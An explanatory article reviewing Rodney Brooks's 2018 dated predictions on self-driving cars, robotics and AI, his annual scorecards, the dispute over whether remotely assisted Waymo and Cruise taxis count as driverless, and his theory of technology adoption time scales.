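# Rodney Brooks's dated predictions on self-driving cars, robots and AI, 2018 to 2026

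## Rodney Brooks and the predictions he published in 2018

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist who led the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded several robot companies. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions on his blog about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Each January since then he has posted a "Predictions Scorecard", in which he marks the predictions whose dates have arrived. He plans to continue until 2050, when he will be 95. Many readers in 2018 thought he was a pessimist because his dates were much later than the ones companies were announcing.

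Brooks became a graduate student in AI in January 1976 and has worked in the field ever since. He joined the MIT faculty in 1984, directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003, and was then founding director of the larger Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007, according to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025). He is known for his research on robots that react directly to sensor input, without a detailed internal model of the world. This approach is behind his 1991 argument that machines should act on the world through a body.

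He has also sold robots in large numbers. iRobot, which he co-founded, released the Roomba vacuum cleaner in September 2002 at a price of $200. Rethink Robotics, his next large venture, delivered thousands of robots with arms and an upper body but no legs to factories between 2012 and 2018, according to Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). His current company, Robust.AI, makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories. He therefore has long experience of turning laboratory machines into products, and a commercial interest in which machines people believe in. Brooks answered "Probably not" when he asked himself in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022) whether he could be unbiased after 45 years in the field.

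### The expectations of 2017

In 2017 carmakers, their suppliers and ride-hailing firms were giving dates for cars at Level 4 or Level 5, the top two grades on the industry's scale of driving automation. A Level 4 car can drive without a human ready to take over, but only within a set area and under set conditions, such as dry weather. A Level 5 car has no limits on place or weather, and as of January 2026 no company claimed to have reached that level.

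Brooks took a snapshot of these forecasts in March 2017 from a website that collected them, and he has reprinted it repeatedly in his scorecards. Audi had promised a fully autonomous car by 2017. The chairman of Daimler had said in 2014 that such cars could be ready by 2025, but Brooks (2020) noted that by November 2019 the company was announcing a "reality check". Brooks (2024) described his own car predictions as a reaction to these forecasts, none of which he had expected to come true on time. Seventeen of the forecasts had fallen due by then, and he counted none as fulfilled.

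In AI the excitement was about deep learning, in which computers learn from examples using artificial neural networks. These networks consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable weight, adds the products and a threshold value, and squeezes the sum into a narrow range, such as minus one to one. To train the network, engineers show it an example, compare its output with the correct one, and work backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change to reduce the error. "Deep" refers to the number of layers, which had risen from two or three to around 12 by 2012. That year a deep network beat the established methods at recognising what photographs show, and money and students poured into the field.

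Brooks, who called himself a "techno-realist", objected to what people concluded from deep learning, though he did not dispute that it worked. He recalled that the press and the public feared that truck driving and all manual labour would soon disappear, or hoped that roads would soon be safe, and he wanted to "slow down those expectations".

This reflected a general view that Brooks stated at the start of the 2018 post, that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to come into use after someone has shown that it can work. His example from driving was the van of Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues in Munich, which in 1987 drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour, with people inside. Thirty years later, a few weeks before Brooks wrote, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, began running cars with nobody in them on public roads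 in Phoenix. When setting his dates, Brooks therefore gave great weight to how much of a technology was already in large-scale use.

Brooks also put dates on his predictions so that people could hold him accountable for them. He complained that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics were all making bold claims about AI without bearing any responsibility for being right or wrong.

### Three tables and three kinds of date

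The car table has 18 rows, including ones on driverless taxis, special lanes and parking garages for driverless cars, electric car sales, and flying cars. The robotics and AI table has 14 rows. Five are about the reputation of deep learning and what would come after it, and most of the others are about things a robot or program might one day do, such as climb the stairs of an ordinary house or hold a long conversation. The third table has 11 rows on human spaceflight and fast transport, from paid suborbital flights to a colony on Mars.

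Since some rows carry more than one date, the 43 rows hold 53 dates in all. Apart from one bare "2025", every date takes one of these forms:

| Form | What Brooks predicts | Example from the 2018 post | He is right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET (no earlier than) | The event will not happen before the stated year | A driverless taxi service in a major US city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points: NET 2032 | No such service exists by the end of 2031 |
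| BY | The event will have happened by the stated year | Stories in the popular press that the era of deep learning is over: BY 2020 | Such stories appear by the end of 2020 |
| NIML (not in my lifetime) | The event will not happen before 2050 | A robot with any real idea of its own existence: NIML | No such robot exists by the end of 2049 |

A NET date and a BY date together define a window. For instance, Brooks expected a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Windows are rare. Of the 32 rows on cars, robotics and AI, 21 have only a NET date, and such a prediction holds even if the event never happens.

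Brooks chose a span of 32 years because he would be 95 when it ended and supposed he would be too tired to keep arguing about who had been right. He expected a lot of arguing. Shortly before the post, he had written on Twitter that the last time people went to the Moon and back, they did it without AI or machine learning. A widely shared reply objected that the Apollo programme had tracked its spacecraft with Kalman filtering, a statistical method for estimating a position from noisy measurements, and that this was a form of machine learning. Brooks thought the objection was plainly wrong, since a Kalman filter keeps nothing it could apply to a later problem. The episode persuaded him to state his predictions as exactly as he could, though he admitted that exactness was "almost impossible". He also predicted that people would claim some of his events had already happened.

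Brooks defined some of his predictions more precisely than others. The 2018 post defines a flying car as a vehicle that can go anywhere a car can go. A person in office clothes, with a few hours of training but no pilot's licence, must be able to take it on a 100-mile trip, much of it in the air, without arranging anything beforehand. This definition clearly excludes small electric helicopters. The post has no comparable definition of "driverless", and much of the later dispute over the car table is about what that word means.

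Brooks stated clearly that his milestones for driverless cars were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and that the real test would come when the owners of driverless taxis or garages were making money. A free trial service with an engineer watching every ride would not meet this standard. Two of his robot predictions instead give separate dates for different stages. For example, he predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home would appear no earlier than (NET) 2026 as a laboratory demonstration, 2030 as an expensive product and 2035 as an affordable one.

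### How he marks them

A year later, in the first scorecard, Brooks (2019) set out the rules for marking his predictions. He promised to review the list every January for 32 years, "if I last that long", and to leave the original post unchanged, including its typing errors. Each scorecard would copy the tables and add a column for comments on what had happened.

The copies have one error, in the row for a first driverless taxi service with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. The original post and the scorecards up to January 2021 list it as NET 2022, but those from January 2022 onward list it as NET 2021. Brooks stated in 2026 that he had changed none of the original text in the tables. The error does not affect his mark, because in his view no such service existed before either year.

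He marks each date with a colour:

- Green means that he was right.
- Tomato red means that he was too pessimistic: the event came sooner than he had said.
- Deep blue means that he was too optimistic: he had said BY a certain year, and the year passed without the event.
- Light blue is for a NET date that he first marked as right, when years go by and the event still has not come.

The row on driverless lanes shows how the scoring works. Brooks predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for cars in "truly driverless mode" would open no earlier than 2021, and he guessed that it would be the left lane of Highway 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley. If one had opened in 2019, the date would have turned red. None did, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021) Brooks called himself "technically correct" and added that nobody seemed to be working on the idea. A year later,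 builders were working on the left lanes of the 101 to make a toll lane, not a driverless one, and he changed the colour to light blue. He had assumed that others would also see reserved lanes as the quickest safe route to self-driving, and he now doubted that he deserved credit for predicting the delay of something nobody was attempting.

Brooks first marked a prediction red in January 2021. He had written that venture capitalists would not learn before 2021 that a start-up needs more than an existing product "+ Deep Learning". He now judged that many had learned it sooner, and attributed his mistake to frustration with them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023) gives the totals after five years as 14 green dates, one red, one light blue and one deep blue, the first of that colour.

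Brooks (2025) added another category, "hemming and hawing", for events that look like ones he had predicted for a later year but, he argues, are not what the companies had promised, usually because people are helping out of sight. The main example is his taxi prediction for 2032. When he added the category, Waymo was already running a service in San Francisco that looked to passengers much like the one he had described, but human staff could advise the cars remotely.

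### From the first scorecard to July 2026

Brooks has published eight scorecards, one each January from 2019 to 2026. He had little to score in the early ones. He called the 2020 and 2021 scorecards "boring", and in them he worried mainly that he had believed too much of the hype. By January 2022 he thought overall progress would be slower than he had predicted in 2018.

Late that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in his scorecards from 2023 on Brooks has had to deal with a technology that isn't named in the 2018 tables. ChatGPT is built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, the model computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Such a network can have hundreds of billions of weights. Nearly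 all LLMs use a network design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in June 2017, half a year before Brooks wrote his list. In January 2024 Brooks called ChatGPT and similar systems the "indisputable next big thing" and counted his prediction of a next big thing as fulfilled.

By 2025 most of the dates close at hand had passed. On 26 March of that year he posted five new predictions on social media, and later collected them in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. They have no individual years and describe how things will stand during the decade up to 1 January 2036:

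- Successful quantum computers will imitate particular physical systems directly, and will matter mostly for materials and physics.
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and the key measure will be how often humans have to intervene.
- The hands of humanoid robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" beside human ones, and walking humanoids will be unsafe to stand near unless someone invents new kinds of mechanism.
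- Researchers will try out several replacements for today's simple artificial neurons, with no clear winner by 2036.
- LLMs will need other software around them to keep them within bounds, and companies will compete over that software.

In the eighth scorecard, in January 2026, Brooks judged that the 2018 list had held up "pretty well" and that he had on the whole been a little too optimistic. He also announced that he would remove the long tables during the year. He did so on 26 July 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), where he scored seven more predictions before their dates arrived. Five of these concerned cars and robots. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, that no major city would bar human drivers from a district before 2027, and that electric cars would not make up 30% of US sales before 2027.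 He had also predicted that two kinds of robot would not appear before 2028: one that gives elderly people physical help with several daily tasks, and one that carries parcels from the van to the inside of the front door. Brooks marked all five predictions as right, reasoning that none of these things could happen in the time left.

That leaves 19 of the 53 dates open, none of them before 2030. Nine are in the car table and seven are in the robotics and AI table. Five of the 19 are "not in my lifetime" predictions. Brooks will still post every January and will discuss each of the old predictions when its year comes.

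## What counts as a driverless taxi

In his 2018 car table, Brooks made separate predictions for two kinds of driverless taxi service. The first would start no earlier than 2022, would run only in certain weather and at certain hours, and would pick up and drop off passengers only at points marked like bus stops. The second would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points, and would start no earlier than 2032, even if it covered only part of a city. Beside the later date he noted, "This is what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today."

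The 2018 post doesn't say whether a taxi still counts as driverless if people in an office can help it. Brooks partly answered this in January 2019, when he described truly driverless as "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". The few services companies had announced by then all had safety drivers on board. Some also ran on fixed routes, so he considered them shuttle buses, and the others accepted only a few approved passengers. He expected more argument once a service became truly driverless.

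### Waymo in Chandler

During 2019 Waymo began to carry passengers without a driver in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. In January 2020 Brooks called this "a big step forward" but did not accept it as the service he had predicted. He gave several reasons:

- Chandler has about 250,000 residents and is the 84th largest city in the US, and he doubted that most Americans would think of it as a major one.
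- The service was not open to the public. Waymo had started with a few hundred people whom it had approved while the cars still had safety drivers, and it forbade them to talk about anything that went wrong. By the end of 2019 it had 1,500 monthly users.
- A remote safety driver watched every ride, although one person could watch more than one car.
- The cars did not run in the rain, when demand for taxis is highest in most cities.

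The rain should not have counted, because the prediction allows weather limits. Chandler's size is a better reason, and would be enough even if nobody had been watching the cars.

In October 2020 Waymo opened the Chandler service to the public, and a news headline described it as an "actual public, driverless taxi service". Brooks responded in his next scorecard, "No, not, no." He had read further down in the story that the cars still had "remote overseers". Waymo would not say how many cars each of them handled, and he took this as a sign that there might be a full-time person for every car. That inference was weak, because a company can have many reasons to withhold such a number, and Brooks had written a year earlier that one person could watch several cars.

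Brooks was also annoyed with reporters, and drew up nine questions for them to ask any company that claims to be testing driverless cars. Three are about whether the car has help from an employee inside it, a person watching from elsewhere, or a second car following behind. Four are about limits on hours, weather, streets and pick-up points. The last two are whether passengers can change their destination or get out early, and whether they can talk to the car itself rather than to a remote employee.

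The question about remote staff is unusually strict. Brooks asked whether they could intervene in any way, "even just commanding that the car stop" or setting a point on the road for a stuck car to drive to. In 2019 he had ruled out only remote operation. A year after the nine questions, he wrote that a self-driving car had meant one with nobody "in the loop at a company office", in a chase car or in the front seats.

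In the same January 2022 scorecard, he marked his prediction of a restricted service as correct. He wrote that no such service had begun "in any meaningful way, even in Chandler", where staff were in constant contact with the cars and sometimes sent a human driver to rescue one. He added that his date would probably prove wildly optimistic.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Brooks has been trying self-driving cars for longer than most people. *No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services* (Brooks, 2022) describes a ride in April 2012 in one of Google's cars, with a man in the driver's seat who kept his hands and feet off the controls. In May 2022 Brooks took three rides in one evening with Cruise, the self-driving company of General Motors (GM), with nobody in the front seats. Cruise was running about 32 cars in San Francisco from around 10.30 pm to 5 am, only in good weather.

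The Cruise cars Brooks rode in were slow and overcautious. On one ride the car went ten blocks out of its way, apparently to avoid traffic, and it tended to make three right turns instead of one left turn across oncoming cars. On another it stopped beside a building site, so he had to walk out into the traffic to get in. The journeys took twice as long as with a human driver. Even so, in January 2023 Brooks called the service "truly driverless" and congratulated Cruise on getting further than anyone else, though he thought profits were decades away.

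If Brooks was right to call Cruise driverless, his prediction of a restricted service was very good. In 2022, the earliest year he had originally allowed, Cruise was operating in a major city with limits on weather and hours, and only the marked stops were missing. If Cruise was not driverless, no such service had started before 2022, so the prediction still holds. Whether remote help disqualifies Cruise therefore matters for the 2032 date but not for this one.

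In 2023 both Cruise and Waymo opened paid services in San Francisco that ran day and night, for people who had joined a waiting list. Brooks took roughly three dozen more Cruise rides that year, as he reported in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III* (2023). On the last one, on 19 October, he feared for his life. Another car came straight at his in a junction, and his stopped dead, as Cruise cars tended to do in that situation, but the other driver braked in time.

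By then Cruise was in serious trouble. Early that month a human-driven car had hit a pedestrian and thrown the person into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over the victim and then dragged the person another 20 feet while trying to pull off the road. California suspended the company's driverless operations in late October. The *Los Angeles Times* column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that sceptics might feel vindicated, but the suspension was about safety and what Cruise had told investigators, not whether its cars were driverless.

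The *New York Times* reported on 3 November 2023 that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per car, and that they stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Brooks quoted the report at length in January 2024. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on 4 November that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time on average. He said the newspaper's mileage figure counted every request that a car sent. Cars often sent requests before it was clear that they needed help, he said, and many resolved the problem before anyone looked. Other requests took seconds because the car only needed confirmation that it could proceed, and a few took longer because someone had to guide it. He believed the 1.5 workers included people who cleaned, charged and repaired the cars.

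The two accounts are compatible. At an average of 12 miles an hour, for example, a car covers 2.5 to 5 miles in about 12 to 25 minutes. If it receives help for 2 to 4% of that time, each request lasts 15 seconds to a minute. Cruise's cars therefore did nearly all of the driving but also received help on most trips longer than a few miles.

Brooks focused on the requests. "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS," he wrote beside the prediction of a restricted service, and added that people should assume the same of Waymo until it clearly stated otherwise. Beside the 2032 date he wrote that it had looked close "until the dirty laundry came out". He admitted that Cruise had fooled him and that this was embarrassing, because he publishes the scorecards to stop people from falling for hype.

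His surprise is odd, because three years earlier he had reported that a remote employee monitored each of Cruise's test cars. He seems to have assumed that Cruise had stopped this monitoring once it began charging for rides, and he did not ask his own nine questions about the service he was using.

### Waymo and the "hemming and hawing" category

GM closed Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending $10 billion on it. Waymo gave 4 million rides that year, and Brooks had become a customer. He mostly felt safe in its cars. On his first trip home, the car pulled up behind a parked 18-wheel truck surrounded by green cones, waited a long time, and then went round it. He guessed that a remote worker had told it to. He usually complained that the car sometimes dropped him half a block from his house, even in the rain, and that he had no way to change this.

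In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032, eight years early. He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of turning the date red. He objected to counting Waymo's service because it had "humans in the loop" and offered less choice of pick-up and drop-off points than a human driver would.

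The objection about humans is the main one, and it works as follows:

1. In 2018 a driverless car meant one that needs no human input once it knows its destination.
2. Waymo's cars call on people outside the car for help.
3. The service in San Francisco is therefore not the one he said would come no earlier than 2032, and the prediction stands.

Some readers thought that no service could ever meet this standard. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News that included sashank_1509 and benreesman (2025), one commenter argued that Brooks could go on claiming to be right until Waymo cut its cars off from the internet. The commenter reasoned that if every car in the country needed even one intervention per 1,000 miles, there would be billions of interventions a year, so Brooks could always say that people were still driving. Another commenter, who had ridden in Waymo's cars, was convinced that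 they can drive.

### What the word meant in 2018

Brooks has good evidence for the first step of his argument. The companies of 2017 had promised cars that would drive themselves, and did not mention remote helpers in their forecasts. As Brooks pointed out, driverless taxis were meant to save drivers' wages, and a company saves less if it has to pay people to stand by. He also settled on his strict definition early, so he did not invent it to escape an error. He excluded remote operation in January 2019 and was asking about lesser kinds of remote help by January 2021, four years before he needed this argument to defend the 2032 date.

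However, none of this is in the 2018 post, where Brooks used "driverless" mainly for cars with nobody at the wheel. He repeated a joke that customers could recognise a driverless Uber because it had two people in the front seat instead of one. He also described Waymo's empty cars in Phoenix, which someone on Twitter had called the first "driverless driverless cars". A reader in 2018 could reasonably have taken his taxi predictions to be about cars with nobody in the front seats, with or without remote help.

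In January 2026 Brooks added that "self driving" had implicitly meant Level 4, and that cars which rely on remote humans fall somewhat short of it. The standard that defines the levels, J3016 from the engineers' association SAE International, does not support him on this. SAE added definitions of two kinds of remote help to it in 2021. In *remote driving*, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In *remote assistance*, a person gives information or advice to a car in a situation it cannot manage, so that it can continue its trip, but the automated system still does the driving. The standard allows remote assistance for cars in driverless operation. Level 4 requires that a car can bring itself to a safe stop without a human, but not that it can finish every trip without one.

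Waymo's staff give remote assistance, by Brooks's own account. He wrote in 2025 that they do not control the steering wheel, brakes or accelerator but give "advice that overrides some of the algorithms", such as an instruction to move into the next lane and go round a truck. The 2021 definitions show that engineers found it natural to call a car driverless while someone was advising it, so Brooks's meaning was one of at least two reasonable ones. The definitions do not establish what people meant in 2018.

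### How much help the cars get

Waymo has acknowledged that people help its cars, but how often they do is much less clear. Brooks (2025) cited reports of one input for every one to two miles, and a year later he wrote that people believed it was "every few miles". He did not name a source for either figure. One Hacker News commenter had heard from friends that the cars went more than 100 miles between inputs, which is no better as evidence.

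How much help the cars need matters more than whether they get any. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion proposed a sensible test, under which cars are self-driving if they need help every 20 or 100 miles and one worker can look after dozens of them, but not really if they need it every mile or two and a worker has to pay constant attention to one or two cars. Brooks partly agrees. He chose the intervention rate as the key measure in his 2025 predictions because it will determine whether the cars are profitable.

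If a car needs help 2 to 4% of the time, as in Cruise's figures, one worker could in principle serve 25 to 50 cars, provided that requests never overlapped. That would remove most of the cost of drivers, though not the cost of the people who clean, charge and repair the cars. In practice requests do overlap, so the company has to keep extra staff for busy moments. Vogt wrote that Cruise was deliberately overstaffed for this reason and expected to need fewer people per car as the fleet grew. Gary Marcus, in *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, drew the opposite lesson, noting that Cruise had more support staff than vehicles and, for the time being, was losing money instead of saving it.

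Marcus, another well-known AI sceptic, also doubted that companies could rely on remote driving in the long run, because data connections are too slow and unreliable. Someone steering from a distance needs a connection that never fails, whereas someone who only answers the car's questions can take several seconds, since the car is still responsible for not hitting anything. The car may have to stand still until the answer comes.

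In his latest scorecard, Brooks described an encounter with an empty Waymo in November 2025. A delivery truck was unloading outside his house on a steep, narrow street, with a nine-foot load sticking out at the side, and the Waymo tried to squeeze past on its way down the hill. Brooks thought it had not seen the delivery driver, so he walked straight at the car until it backed away. It tried twice more, paused, turned halfway round, stopped for a few seconds, and drove off up the hill. Brooks inferred that the car had called for help and that a person had told it where to go, probably with a mouse click. He wrote that any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

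This account is inferred from how the car moved, and Waymo has not confirmed it. If it is right, someone gave the car a single instruction at the end of a long muddle. That would count as remote assistance under SAE's definition and as a human in the loop under Brooks's.

In July 2026 Brooks described three groups of people who do work that a human taxi driver would otherwise do. Customer agents talk to passengers who report a problem, remote staff give the cars commands, and gig workers with an app called Honk go out to do things a car cannot, such as closing a door a passenger left open. Waymo pays around $20 for this last kind of job.

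Brooks contrasted this with his own company's robots. Robust.AI's machines work in warehouses across North America without any remote operators. "They just work," he wrote, though he added that anyone in the building can take hold of a robot and redirect it. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because the robots have people beside them who can help and do not have to cross San Francisco in traffic.

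### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Waymo's dependence on its remote staff was clearest one Saturday when they could not keep up during a power cut in San Francisco. The outage began in the late morning and had spread across large parts of the city by nightfall. Local rules require drivers to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop, and most people do this anyway. Many Waymo cars stopped and did not move on. They soon blocked junctions where the company had sent a lot of cars.

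Three days later Waymo published an explanation, which Brooks quoted. Its software treats dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but a car "may occasionally request a confirmation check" before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. City officials were urging people to stay off the streets, so Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

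Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It said it would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross "more decisively". It also said it had trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars.

Brooks takes a confirmation check to mean that a person looks at images from the car's cameras and tells the car what to do. He estimated that perhaps 1,000 cars were on the road, and concluded that Waymo had too few people on duty. In his view, the company had left a debugging feature in its software, deployed it at large scale without the staff to support it, and now planned to solve the problem by removing the feature. He also wondered what would happen in an earthquake, when the mobile network might fail and the people on duty would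 have their own safety to think about. He objected that Waymo was making emergency workers compensate for what its cars cannot do.

The episode supports the second step of his argument well, because some of the cars stood in a junction until a remote worker responded, whereas a taxi driver would not have had to wait for anyone. It also exposes a weakness in the calculation of 25 to 50 cars per worker, which assumes that requests come at different times. A power cut makes many cars send the same request at once, so a company with plenty of staff for an ordinary day can have far too few when the city most needs clear roads.

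But the power cut does not show that remote staff were driving the cars, or that the cars could not cross by themselves. Waymo responded by making the cars ask for help less often, which would be reckless if they could not handle dark signals without it. The company did not publish how many requests the cars made or how many cars got stuck. Without these figures, the cars could have made the 7,000 crossings mostly on their own or relied on remote staff all day.

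### The 2032 date after July 2026

Brooks scored the 50-city prediction early, in July 2026, and changed what he counted as driverless. "At the time I meant really driverless," he wrote, but the world had "changed out from under me", and he would now accept services like Waymo's, in which a person can intervene remotely. He still excluded services with a safety driver in either front seat, which ruled out Tesla's. The change made the prediction easier to prove wrong, but he still marked it right because Waymo was far short of 50 cities.

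He did not make the same change for the 2032 date. Since 2025 he has treated it as a case of hemming and hawing, and he seems to regard it as closed. In the July post he lists seven car dates from 2031 to 2045 but counts only six as still open, which makes sense if he left out 2032. He also claimed credit there for accuracy when companies deliver something other than what they promised, even if people are happy with it.

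There are two problems with this. First, Brooks has accepted remote help as compatible with "driverless" where doing so could not hurt his score, but not where it would turn a green or undecided date red. The word should mean the same thing in both rows of the table. Second, the 2032 prediction describes a service that people can use, and compares it with what Uber and Lyft already offered. Brooks was right that the companies had promised more than they delivered, but the prediction does not mention their promises.

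Even if remote help no longer counts against Waymo, Brooks still objects to its pick-up and drop-off points. He repeated the objection after two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, saying that the car chooses where to meet him and rarely stops right at his house. A human driver will roll forward a few metres if the passenger asks, so the difference is real. But it is small compared with the difference between the two services he described in 2018, one with marked stops like a bus and one that let passengers go where they liked. A taxi that stops half a block from the door is much closer to the second.

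Brooks's one remaining defence is his 2018 condition that the owners of such a service must be making money, though he has not used it in his comments on this date. In January 2026 he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, but he gave no figure for profit and still thought the company might fail. If he insists on a profit, the 2032 prediction is undecided. If he judges it by the service alone, with the allowance for remote help that he made in July 2026, he was too pessimistic by about eight years and should mark the date red.

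## How fast new technology reaches everyday use

Brooks based his dates on a theory about how long a working machine takes to come into everyday use. In 2018 he stated it as a rule for telling easy technologies from hard ones, and in August 2026 he expanded it into four time scales. The best test of the theory is the part of his car table that covers adoption and sales, such as how many cities have driverless taxis and how many buyers choose electric cars.

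### Easy and hard technologies

In the 2018 post Brooks judged each technology by how much of it people had already built and used:

- If nobody has shown it in a laboratory, it is "a long, long way off", even if the physics allows it.
- If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off.
- If versions of it are already in use at scale, and the remaining work is mostly gradual improvement, it may arrive before too long.

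By this rule, Brooks considered electric cars and reusable rockets easy because engineers already knew how to solve most of the problems. An electric car needs a new source of power, but its brakes, wheels, steering and windscreen wipers have a century of mass production behind them. Reusable rockets also had precedents, although they looked revolutionary. Germany had built 5,200 liquid-fuelled V-2 rockets in two years during the Second World War, and jet-powered machines had been landing vertically since the 1950s. Brooks still thought the work was brave and inventive.

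Brooks's main example of a hard technology was the hyperloop, a plan to send passengers in sealed capsules through tubes at hundreds of miles an hour. Nobody had demonstrated anything close to it. Engineers would have to invent the seals, the life support, a way for capsules to pass stations without stopping, and a procedure for a capsule stuck a hundred miles from the nearest station. Brooks predicted that there would be no regular service between two cities before 2050, and he has already marked this prediction correct because the last hyperloop company has closed.

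A new technology can spread slowly even when no technical obstacle stands in the way. Brooks's example was IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses. The old system, IPv4, has room for only about 4 billion addresses, and engineers had defined its replacement by 1996. In 2010 the target date for the switch was 2012. In 2014 IPv4 still carried 99% of traffic, and at the end of 2017 the share of IPv6 ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic. Brooks wrote that the factors he usually considers (how often people replace equipment, how mature the solution is and how much they need it) would have led him to expect universal use by about 2010.

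The IPv6 case shows that the rule can help estimate when a technology could be ready, but not when people will adopt it. The rule therefore suits NET ("no earlier than") dates, which give only the earliest time something could happen, much better than BY dates.

### The four time scales

Brooks published the longer version on 1 August 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He distinguishes four processes that run at different speeds:

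1. **Research.** A new idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943 and settled on the standard artificial neuron by 1960, but deep networks took over image labelling only in 2012. Once the laboratory version works, there is often a gold rush, with a major refinement every six months or so.
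2. **Hype.** A topic can go from obscurity to the daily business press very quickly. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for "AI agents", and a year later Brooks could hardly find an AI advertisement on a bus that was about anything else.
3. **Deployment at scale.** Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
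4. **Reshaping the economy.** This takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale, as with electricity in homes, commercial air travel and container shipping.

Brooks thinks bad predictions come from mixing up these time scales. For example, someone sees refinements arrive every six months during a gold rush and concludes that the economy will change in a year or two.

Brooks's software example is the operating system Unix. Bell Labs began developing it in 1969, and companies were selling versions 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows dominated the market. Linux, a free version, followed in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. It now runs on most back-end systems and billions of mobile devices.

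In *Deployment at scale takes decades* (2025), Brooks gave an example from his own research. A robot that maps a building while moving through it gradually loses track of its position. In 1985 Brooks and two researchers in Toulouse independently proposed that when the robot recognises a place it has visited before, it should correct its estimates of all the positions in between. Hundreds of people then spent 20 years trying to make this practical. The method now works at large scale, partly thanks to cheap graphics chips, and Brooks's warehouse robots depend on it.

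These histories are convincing about how long research takes, but less so about deployment, because Brooks has no fixed rule for when to start or stop counting. He ends the Linux history in the year Microsoft accepted Linux, which is a very late measure of success because Microsoft sold its main rival. He starts the history of self-driving cars in 1987, with a research demonstration of a van on the motorway near Munich. Counting from a finished product instead gives only about six years by 2026, since Waymo opened its Chandler service to the public in 2020.

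A reader commented that the cycles seemed to be getting shorter and that generative AI might need 10 years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different mistake", which people had made about each of his examples. However, he had picked examples of slow adoption, which cannot show that fast adoption never happens.

### Driverless taxis in 10 cities and in 50

Brooks predicted in 2018 that restricted driverless taxi services would not reach 10 major US cities before 2025, or 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028. The 10-city prediction also required that the same cars work with human drivers at other times. He expected this dual use to make sense once sensors were cheap. Tesla had encouraged its customers to think that their own cars would earn money as taxis, but in 2024 it announced a purpose-built vehicle instead. Brooks marked the 10-city date as right in January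 2025, admitted that he "got suckered" by Tesla's hype, and now doubts that dual use will happen before 2050.

Without the dual-use condition, the date was still right and quite accurate. Waymo served three cities at the end of 2024 and five at the end of 2025, and it passed ten during 2026. It served 14 in September, after openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Later counts range from 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) to 15 cities in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf). They differ partly because San Jose can count as a separate city or as part of the San Francisco area.

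Brooks reasoned in January 2026, when reviewing his 50-city date, that Waymo had promised to go from five cities to ten that year and would then need a fivefold increase in 2027, which he thought unlikely. He repeated this in July, when he marked the prediction as right 18 months early. But Waymo then reached 15 cities, so it now needs a 3.3-fold increase to reach 50. That is slightly more than the tripling it managed in 2026, and another tripling would bring it to 45.

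The task is harder than multiplication suggests, though. Waymo added ten cities in 2026 and would have to add 35 in 2027, or about three a month. Zoox adds no cities to the count, because it operates only in Las Vegas and San Francisco, where Waymo already operates. Suburbs might raise the count slightly. Chandler is among the 100 biggest cities, so a strict count could include it as well as Phoenix. Brooks's prediction will very probably hold, but by November it was less safe than he thought in July.

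The number of cities is also a poor measure of how many cars are on the road. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduced figures that Bloomberg gathered on Waymo's fleet. The table shows them beside estimates for August 2025 that Brooks found on a website.

| Area | Cars, August 2025 | Cars, September 2026 | Service area in 2026 (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 800 | over 1,200 | over 330 |
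| Los Angeles | 500 | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | 400 | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | 100 | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | 36 | over 200 | over 100 |
| Nine newer areas together | 0 | about 700 | about 540 |

More than four-fifths of the cars were still in the same five cities as in 2025. Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio had only dozens of cars each.

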